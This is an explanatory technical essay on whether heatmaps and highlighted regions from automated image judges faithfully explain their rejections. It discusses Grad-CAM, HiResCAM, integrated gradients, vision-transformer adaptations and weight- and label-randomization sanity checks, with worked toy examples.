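# When pointing to a location explains a judgment

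## What a highlighted region claims about a rejection

An automated judge is a model that accepts or rejects an output by scoring or classifying it. Companies and researchers use judges to filter pictures from image generators, to screen photographs that people upload, and to help train new generators. A score alone gives the person who receives it little information, so some developers have the judge mark a place in the picture as well. The mark may be a box, a group of grid cells, or a heatmap (also called a saliency map), which gives each part of the picture a number for its importance to the verdict. Such a mark sometimes explains the verdict, but sometimes it only points to a plausible place, which readers can naturally mistake for an explanation.

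Suppose someone asks an image generator for a woman waving from a train window, and the woman in the picture has six fingers on one hand. An evaluator gives the picture 4 out of 10 for perceptual quality, the service rejects everything below 5, and the user gets a rejection notice with red squares over the hand. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) lists hands with more than five fingers among the typical failures in a large collection of generated pictures. It reports that only about 10% of those pictures were free of artifacts and implausible content.

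The evaluator resembles the one in *VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and writes text) trained to grade generated pictures. The model treats a picture as a 16 by 16 grid of cells. It writes its scores, each from 0 to 10, and then lists the cells that contain defects. A small program with fixed templates turns this output into English. For a test picture of a king playing with his servants, the program's sentence put perceptual quality at 4 out of 10, "driven by extensive visual artifacts in the center", with the rows and columns in brackets.

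The causal phrase "driven by" comes from the template. The model had already written the score before it started listing cells, so the list cannot have produced the score, although both may have come from the same processing of the picture. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations match the predicted scores and cells but do not verify that these are correct or identify what caused the defects. One failure they print shows that the score and cells can disagree widely, since the model gave a picture 9 out of 10 for perceptual quality but flagged problems across its center.

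### Four readings of one mark

The user who sees red squares over the hand could take them to mean any of the following:

- There is a flaw here.
- The judge's verdict depended on this region.
- A particular property of this region was the reason for the verdict.
- A person would accept this region as a reason for the verdict.

Anyone can check a picture for a flaw, for example by counting the fingers on the hand, without knowing anything about the judge. But people agree on the location of flaws less than one might expect. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 16 new annotators re-mark the test pictures of a defect dataset and compared the new boxes with the old. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with every missed or extra box. For visual artifacts, the score was 0.278 when a match required the overlap to be at least half of the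 two boxes' combined area, and 0.462 when it required at least a tenth.

Whether the verdict depended on the hand is a question about the model, so examining the hand alone cannot answer it. Someone would have to change the hand and see whether the score changes, or examine how the model produced the score.

A highlighted region may not show which property of an object led to the rejection. If the region covers a hand, the fault could be the number of fingers, the skin texture, the pose, the blur, or simply the presence of a hand. One judge might mark the picture down for a sixth finger, while another might mark down every picture with a hand in it because generated hands so often go wrong. Both could highlight the same squares. Zhang and colleagues instruct annotators to label green eyes a mismatch if the prompt asked for blue ones, but to label distorted eyes an artifact whatever the prompt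 was. Because different faults can share a location, they had annotators attach a type and a short written reason to every box, and prohibited "looks wrong" in favor of reasons like "left hand has six fingers". A model trained on such data also produces a written reason, which narrows down the alleged flaw. But that reason is another output, and it does not establish whether the sixth finger affected the judge's score.

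Finally, whether a person accepts a highlighted region as an explanation is a fact about the audience. Little follows from one reading of the highlight to another, except that if the number of fingers was the reason for the verdict, then the verdict depended on the hand.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual vocabulary for this comes from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, adopt two terms from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. (Du and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly, for a sentence that matches the model's printed scores and cells.) The reading that a person would accept the mark concerns plausibility. The readings about dependence and about the property concern faithfulness,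 and the reading that a flaw is present concerns neither.

A mark on the hand can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose the judge gave its 4 because of a waxy texture in the sky, while a separate part of the model, which had learned where people usually find fault, put squares on the hand. The user counts six fingers and agrees, so the mark is plausible, but it is unfaithful because the score came from the sky. Now suppose the woman has five normal fingers and the judge marks down any picture with a hand in it. The squares on the hand correctly show where the points were lost, but the user sees nothing wrong and thinks the system is broken. This mark is faithful but implausible, and the user has still learned something true about the judge.

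Something like the plausible error does happen with hands. Zhang and colleagues observed that ImageDoctor, an evaluator that produces heatmaps, tends to highlight faces and hands even when they are anatomically correct. ImageDoctor learned from the dataset of Liang and colleagues, who had noticed their annotators marking more faces and hands than necessary, partly because people pay more attention to them. This over-marking may explain ImageDoctor's tendency, but the link is only a guess. Liang and colleagues describe the problem as minor in their final data, after repeated feedback to the annotators, and faces and hands really did contain more flaws than other parts.

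People are so easily satisfied by a mark on a hand that their approval is poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they oppose using human labels of the right answer in the test. A faithful explanation of a mistaken verdict should show the mistake, but comparing it with what people would have marked penalizes it for doing so.

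Highlights that help people do their work better are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg give the contrived example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and would perform better as a result. The highlights would be a useful signal of the model's reliability, but they would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

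How to measure faithfulness is less settled than the definition suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only a variety of tests, which they traced to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

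Heatmaps rely on the assumption that parts of an image contribute independently to the judgment. This is a strong assumption, because the hand's contribution depends on what surrounds it and on what the user requested. If the prompt had asked for a six-fingered alien, the same pixels should not have counted against the picture. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing the assumption, that researchers rely on it. They expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather have researchers establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

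### A good reason and the actual reason

Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favor an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The normative reason is that the tax will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. A press release about obesity would then justify the tax without explaining why she introduced it.

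The entry adds that a person can have two good reasons for an action and act on only one of them, and that an action can have an explanation but no justification, as when Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful.

The distinction between explaining and justifying a rejection applies to an image evaluator even though it has no motives in Othello's sense. An explanation identifies what in the picture, given how the model works, produced the low score, while a justification shows that the picture deserved to be rejected. A hand with six fingers justifies rejecting a picture that should have been a realistic photograph, whatever the evaluator did. If the train in the picture also has a garbled destination sign, there are two good reasons to reject it, but only one may have affected the score. If the evaluator mistook a shadow beside the little finger for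 a sixth finger, a mark on the shadow explains the rejection, but nothing justifies it. A mark on a real flaw always offers some justification, and people easily assume that it also explains the rejection, because the two usually coincide when the judge is a competent and honest human.

### Where the mark comes from

Developers have four main ways to produce a location.

- They can compute it from the score afterwards, with a procedure that estimates how much each part of the picture mattered to the finished model's output; Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, review a large family of these.
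- They can train a model to predict the marks that people make, as Liang and colleagues did with points that annotators had clicked on flawed regions.
- They can have one component select part of the input before the decision and pass only that part to the component that decides, a design that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine for text.
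- They can have the model write the location into its reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues do with a detector that produces a written reasoning trace and then a list of boxes.

These procedures give a reader different grounds for confidence. A location computed from the score at least depends on the model that made the judgment. But Wang and colleagues point out that a picture has very many parts and only one score, so countless ways of dividing the score among the parts are consistent with it, and there is no correct division to check them against. Marks learned from people are meant to show real flaws, but a model can become very good at producing them without any connection to its own scoring. In the model of Liang and colleagues, the heatmap and the scores come from separate output branches on top of shared features. When a model selects words before deciding, the unselected words play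 no part in the final step, but the selection may not be based on reasons a reader would recognize. A location given in written reasoning comes with an account of how the model reached its judgment, which also needs testing.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that people attribute intentions to a highlight. They may read the same highlight as the model's summary of the text before deciding, or as its attempt to justify a decision it had already made.

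### Appeals, repairs and wrong cues

How much the difference matters depends on what someone wants to do with the mark. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss using it to dispute a decision. A person can object that the model ignored something important, or that the highlighted part should have led to another outcome. Both objections assume that the highlight shows what the decision rested on. If it doesn't, a person whose photograph a service refused argues about the highlighted hand and, even if they win, never gets to contest the actual reason for the refusal. The stakes are higher in Jacovi and Goldberg's court example, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

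A highlighted region can guide a repair without explaining the rejection, as long as the flaw is where the mark is. If a hand has six fingers, an editor can remove one whether or not the extra finger affected the evaluator's score. Liang and colleagues turned predicted heatmaps into masks, had the image generator Muse repaint the masked areas several times, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility score. Zhang and colleagues gave their boxes and written descriptions to an image editor, GPT-Image-1.5, and had two people compare the results blind on 873 samples. The box-guided edits had a real but small advantage over edits guided by ImageDoctor's heatmaps. They were better in 11.00% of comparisons, worse in 3.90%, and no different in the remaining 85.11%. Their detector also found 37.55% fewer defects after the repair, but this result deserves less weight because the same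 detector had guided the editing. If the goal is to get the picture accepted, the region must also be faithful to what determined the score, because a user who corrects the hand when the score depended on the sky will receive a second rejection.

A highlight must be faithful to reveal that a judge uses the wrong cue. Highlights can help a developer tell whether a model attended to the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that the two errors need different remedies. Wang and colleagues cite a well-known case of the first error, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow looks absurd as a reason for calling an animal a wolf, but marking it shows the developer what went wrong. A model that had learned to point where people point would have marked the animal, and people would have accepted the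 explanation without noticing the error.

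## Heatmaps computed from a judge's score

Suppose the judge of the train-window picture outputs only its score of 4 out of 10. A developer can still compute a heatmap, because a neural network turns pixels into a score through a series of arithmetic steps, and calculus gives the effect on the score of a small change at any step. The software that trains networks already does this calculation, working backward from the output one layer at a time. The main methods differ in where in the network they measure the effect and how they turn the result into a picture.

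### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the simplest possible judge, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a judge, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A real network is not linear, but in the neighborhood of one particular picture $x_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S$:

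$$S(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, with one number for each color value of each pixel. To make the heatmap, Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs and keep the largest of each pixel's three numbers. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score more than the same change to a dim one.

The rejected user wants to know what lowered the picture's score, while the gradient shows which small edits would change the score now. The two can differ when the score has stopped responding to small edits. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, $f$ also rises from 0 to 1, then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no importance even though nothing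 else affects the output. An image judge could behave the same way. If the sixth finger already incurs the largest penalty the judge gives for a hand, changing the finger slightly doesn't change the score, and the hand stays dark in the heatmap.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around this by comparing the picture $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of content, usually a black image. They add up the gradients along the straight line between the two, as though the picture were fading in from black. The importance of input $i$ is

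$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in $f$. In general, the importances add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

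The heatmap thus divides up the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's, so its meaning depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero, which is easy to find for an object classifier because a black image contains no objects. The choice is harder for a judge of quality. If a black image scores 1 and the user's picture scores 4, the map divides up the 3 points between them, but the user wants to know why the picture fell 6 points short of a perfect score. A black baseline also makes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ zero for every black pixel, so a black smear across the woman's face would get no importance, however much it lowered the score.

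Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by axioms such as completeness because every experimental test they could think of confused errors of the attribution method with errors of the model. But reasonable axioms still leave some choices open. For example, a judge's score might be the lower of two ratings, which are both 0 for the baseline and 1 and 3 for the picture. Integrated gradients credits the first rating with the entire score, while Shapley-Shubik, a method from the economics of cost sharing, credits each rating with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have found counterexamples to the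 original uniqueness claims, and they supply four replacement sets of axioms. Wang and colleagues point out that a method can satisfy the axioms without producing a meaningful explanation, so even a secure uniqueness proof would not show that the map is useful.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the most popular method for image networks, measures the effect near the end of the chain instead of at the pixels. It is designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Later filters work on the grids from earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but the grids they produce are smaller. Grad-CAM uses the last grids, often only 14 by 14 cells, because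 they record meaningful patterns and still keep some information about position.

Let $y$ be the number to explain, $A^k_{ij}$ the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ the number of cells. The method gives each channel one weight, the average of its gradients, and then adds up the weighted channels:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

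The last step sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only regions that raise $y$. If $y$ is a quality score, the standard map highlights what the judge rated well. A rejected user needs the variant that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, which reverses the sign of the gradient to show the regions that lower the score.

A toy judge with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid illustrates the calculation. One channel responds to finger-like shapes and the other to clear sky. The waving hand is in the top right cell, and the bottom left cell contains a railing with finger-like bars. The judge starts from 6 points, subtracts the finger values in the top two cells and adds the sky values there. The bottom row doesn't affect the score. The picture's score is therefore 6 − (0 + 4) + (2 + 0) = 4.

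| Cell | Finger value | Sky value | Finger gradient, sign reversed | Sky gradient, sign reversed | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Top right (hand) | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom left (railing) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finger channel's weight is the average of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which is 0.5, and the sky channel's weight is −0.5. The hand gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. The top left cell gets 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, which becomes 0. The software then enlarges the grid of four numbers to the size of the picture and colors it.

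Grad-CAM has exposed faults in real networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on their test pictures. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, without changing the number of pictures per class, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement suggests that the maps had highlighted something the classifier used.

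Their broader evidence is weaker. They compared Grad-CAM with maps made by covering patches of the picture and recording the change in score, a method Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means that both maps rank the regions in the same order. That was higher than for the competing methods they tested, but the rankings still differed a lot.

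### How convolutional networks lose position

In the toy example, the railing receives three quarters as much heat as the hand, although nothing in the bottom row affects the score. The error comes from averaging. The finger channel affects the score only in the top row, but Grad-CAM spreads the channel's weight evenly over all four cells, and the railing has a high finger value.

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed a simple correction called HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by the gradient in its own cell before adding up the channels. For the toy judge, this gives 4 for the hand, −2 for the top left cell and 0 for both bottom cells, which add up to the 2 points that the picture lost. They proved that HiResCAM reflects the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully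 connected layer, and that Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. Grad-CAM's single weight per channel is exact only in special cases, such as when the network averages each channel over all positions before a final linear scoring step.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, showed that the error also happens in a trained network of realistic size. They took a standard design with a final grid of 14 by 14 cells and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. As a result, the lowest 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output. The network still learned to classify 66.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the block. They then made pictures with two objects of the same kind, one in the visible part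 and one in the blocked strip.

Grad-CAM put a good deal of heat in the strip, where any heat is wrong by construction. On both sets of pictures, the Euclidean norm of the strip's values was about 22% of the norm of the whole map, which does not mean that 22% of the heat fell in the strip. Six related methods also highlighted the strip, and EigenCAM exceeded 50%. HiResCAM scored zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM had passed earlier tests in which researchers scrambled a network's weights, so passing those tests does not rule out this error.

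The experiment also shows a problem that HiResCAM does not solve, which is that each cell draws on much more of the picture than the square it represents. This is why the researchers had to disconnect almost two thirds of the grid to hide a quarter of the picture. Two stacked filters, each three wide, cover five pixels. Each time the network halves its grid, later filters add twice as many pixels to that reach. By the last layer of this design, a single cell can draw on a square 196 pixels wide. But when the software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, that cell becomes a square only 16 pixels wide. HiResCAM correctly identifies the cells that mattered but not the pixels, so the heat over the woman's hand could partly come from her face or the window frame.

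Enlarging the map also makes it look more precise than it is. The software blends neighboring cells into smooth shapes, so a contour that seems to follow the hand may be interpolated from a few coarse values.

### Vision transformers

Many newer judges are built on vision transformers, in which a cell corresponds even less closely to a place in the picture. A transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention adds to each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. Suppose the third layer adds information about the sixth finger to the token for a patch of sky, and later layers use that information to compute the score. A heatmap from the tenth layer could then mark the sky, where the token started, even though the evidence was on the hand.

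Grad-CAM needs a grid of channels, which a transformer doesn't have, so developers arrange the tokens in the order of their original patches and treat the result as a grid. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this rearrangement does not mean that the transformer still stores information by location. Developers also have to choose a layer, one of about six sets of numbers inside that layer, and a way of averaging the gradients. For a standard 12-layer transformer and two ways of averaging, that makes 144 combinations.

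Wall and colleagues tried these combinations on a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from the middle layers often looked more convincing than those from the last layer, some of which were nearly blank. This classifier computes its answer from one extra token that belongs to no patch, so by the last layer the patch tokens no longer affect the score. With so many maps, a researcher can pick the one that looks best, even without meaning to, and readers cannot tell what the others looked like.

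Most researchers give too little detail to rule this out. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly followed earlier work that specified one, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample came from a few openly accessible venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

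If a judge combines images and text, like the evaluator of Du and colleagues, a developer who wants to explain a written "4 out of 10" would also have to decide which part of the output to explain. In an image-text model that Wall and colleagues tested, each word of the caption had its own heatmap, and the highlighted location changed with both the word and the layer.

### Two accurate networks with different heatmaps

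Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) show in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that a computed heatmap can mislead badly. They trained networks to sort 64-by-64-pixel maps of failed chips on semiconductor wafers into nine classes, including a cluster at the center, a ring around the edge and no defect pattern. Two convolutional networks, a ResNet18 with an added attention module and a DenseNet121, both reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in each class) of 0.901 over three training runs.

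The Grad-CAM maps of the ResNet and the DenseNet rarely agreed. The ResNet's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, wherever the defect was. The DenseNet's blobs were mostly in the lower right or lower left, and they did not follow the defects either. The correlation between heat and failed chips was 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet. This was easy to miss because heatmaps are usually displayed as a transparent layer over the wafer. The wafer's pattern showed through and made an almost fixed blob seem to vary with the defect.

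Jia and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM shows how gradients flow through a particular network, and that the highlighted region reflects the network's learned filters more than the wafer. But the heatmaps might also differ because the networks use different evidence, which they can do even when they are equally accurate. The disagreement between the heatmaps is consistent with both explanations. So is their low correlation with the defects, since a network might rely on something other than the failed chips.

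Changing the wafers gives better evidence. For one wafer with a central defect, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower left, but covering parts of the wafer showed that the network was sensitive to the center. Jia and colleagues also set pixels to zero, from hottest to coolest, and tracked the network's confidence in its original answer. If the hottest pixels are the important ones, confidence falls quickly and its average over the whole process is low. With Grad-CAM, the average was 0.486 for the ResNet and 0.544 for the DenseNet, about the same as when pixels were removed in random order (0.498 and 0.508). With RISE, a method that covers random parts of the input thousands of times and records the effect on the output, the averages were 0.091 and 0.130. So each network was sensitive to pixels that Grad-CAM had failed to identify.

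These figures depend on how the researchers removed the pixels. When they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the averages and the ranking of the networks changed. The comparisons with random order and RISE used only zeros. However, Grad-CAM did much better than RISE on photographs of manufactured products, using networks already trained on a large general collection of pictures, at 0.413 against 0.886 for the ResNet and 0.671 against 0.938 for the DenseNet.

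The size of the wafer maps may be part of the explanation. Standard versions of both networks shrink a picture 32-fold along each side, which would leave a 2 by 2 grid in which each cell could draw on the entire wafer. If the upper left cell carried evidence about a defect in the center, Grad-CAM could correctly identify that cell but highlight the wrong part of the wafer. Jia and colleagues did not test this. The two networks may still use different evidence, because similar results with RISE do not show that its maps marked the same pixels for both. But the corners that Grad-CAM highlighted are poor evidence of what either network used.

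## Whether a heatmap depends on what the judge has learned

Suppose a developer takes the judge that rejected the train-window picture and replaces all its learned weights with random numbers. The scrambled copy has the same layers but has learned nothing about hands, and its scores are meaningless. The developer can still compute a heatmap from it. If that heatmap marks the woman's hand just as the original did, the mark apparently doesn't depend on the judge's training, and it is hard to see how it could explain the rejection.

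*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two randomization checks. The weight check compares a trained network's heatmaps with those of a copy that has random weights. The label check compares them with the heatmaps of a copy trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels.

### The weight check

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled each network in steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, this took 17 steps. They also tried scrambling one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. After each step they recomputed the heatmaps and measured how closely they resembled the originals.

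They used four measures of resemblance. The first two were rank correlations, one calculated with the signs of the values and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges in the two maps. Heatmaps compared with random noise scored close to 0 on all four.

Adebayo and colleagues counted the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. It computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and its maps are sharper than plain gradients. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed too. For one network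 trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights.

Integrated gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, gave mixed results. After several steps of scrambling, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the heatmaps. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but when they were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who showed that their method passes if the signs are kept. The signs are essential for a rejected picture because they separate the regions that lowered the score from those that raised it. But many heatmaps show only the size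 of each value, so their users would not notice that the judge was random.

### The label check

A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorizing which label goes with which picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they matched those labels on more than 95% of the training pictures. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing. If an attribution method produces the same heatmaps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot be showing how the pictures relate to their correct labels.

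The plain gradient and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. With integrated gradients, many values changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network.

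### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no trained model or labels, so it would produce the same drawing for every judge. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with edge drawings and found that some were strikingly similar. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled edge drawings, and these methods also responded least to randomization.

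The comparison matters because an edge drawing often looks like a good explanation. The outline of a bird includes its beak and wings, which people would expect a bird classifier to use. Similarly, an edge drawing of the train-window picture would trace all six fingers, and a user who had just read the rejection notice could mistake the drawing for the reason for the rejection.

A map that looks like an edge drawing may still depend on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can resemble edge drawings, and therefore reports the weight check on 100 photographs. On average, the regions marked for the trained network and the fully random network overlapped in only 4.2% of their combined area. Looking at a map therefore can't reliably show either that it depends on the model or that it doesn't.

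### Why a map can look right with random weights

The simplest cause is multiplication by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so their product with any gradient is 0. The table shows six pixels from one row of such a picture, with two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of the gradient.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
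|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random gradient A | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Value × A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Random gradient B | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Value × B | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both products light up the stroke of the digit and leave the background dark. They differ in the sign of pixel 3 and in which pixel matters most, but a viewer mainly sees the digit. Adebayo and colleagues did the same with whole images and found that the shape of the input dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline includes the same multiplication.

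Convolution can also produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single small filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. In an evenly colored area, the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different ones are active, so the gradient changes, whatever the filter's weights are.

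Guided backpropagation goes further and redraws the picture. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proved this for a random network with one hidden layer and enough units. Let $x$ be the picture, $w_i$ the weights of unit $i$, and $v_i$ the weight that connects the unit to the output. A unit is active only if $w_i \cdot x > 0$, which means that its weights point more toward the picture than away from it. The two methods then compute

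$$\text{gradient} = \sum_{\text{active } i} v_i w_i, \qquad \text{guided} = \sum_{\text{active } i,\ v_i > 0} v_i w_i$$

In the gradient, the $v_i$ are positive and negative at random, so the contributions largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones. The remaining vectors all point partly in the direction of $x$, and their components perpendicular to $x$ cancel, so the sum is approximately a rescaled copy of the picture. For deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues rely on experiments. They conclude that such maps show the input information that passes through the network rather than how much each pixel mattered.

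### When the right answer is the same for both networks

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that a method can fail the weight check because of the pictures it is tested on. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network ought to use the digit and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so the correct heatmap may be nearly the same for both. They suspected a similar problem with ordinary photograph collections, where the labeled object is usually alone and in the center. A service that screens passport photos would have the same problem, since nearly any heatmap would show a face.

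Yona and Greenfeld described a confound in comparing the heatmaps of trained and random networks. The training task determines both what the network learns and which pictures researchers use for the comparison. To separate these effects, they built tasks for which the two networks should have different heatmaps. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

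Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and the plain gradient did equally well. Guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the digit for the network that classified digits and the added shape for the network that classified shapes, while the random network's maps looked different from both. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map was positive only on the espresso, and the random network's map was positive on both.

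This evidence is example pictures rather than measurements, and the trained network in the espresso task was only about 77% accurate. But a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They are also compatible with the proof by Zheng and colleagues, which concerns random networks. A network trained to ignore baboons can suppress the baboon's signal before it reaches the output, leaving guided backpropagation less of the baboon to redraw. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) rightly concludes that a failed weight check counts against a particular combination of method, network and task. The failure still matters to anyone using that combination, because if the real judge and a random one give the same map for a passport photo, the user cannot tell from the map which of them rejected it.

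### Noise and half-scrambled networks

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a heatmap should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The maps that change most are pure noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method draws a new random map every time, the expected covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good performance to this. The loophole closes if the noise stays the same. In a check on video classifiers, *READ* (2026) includes a random map and a map of the center as controls, and both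 have a correlation of 1.00 before and after scrambling.

The other objection is that the upper layers are scrambled first. If the lower layers of a judge do not respond to the sky, its score cannot depend on the sky, even after the layers above are scrambled. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the sky dark both before and after, so the two maps should stay somewhat similar. Binder and colleagues randomized everything above the twelfth layer of a standard network and found that lakes, grass and other even surfaces remained unimportant. They also proved that strongly active channels tend to keep dominating the next layer when its weights are random. If one group of channels is ten times as active as another of the same size, then by their formula the weaker group has about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections,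 which copy information past a layer, so scrambling that layer may change the output very little.

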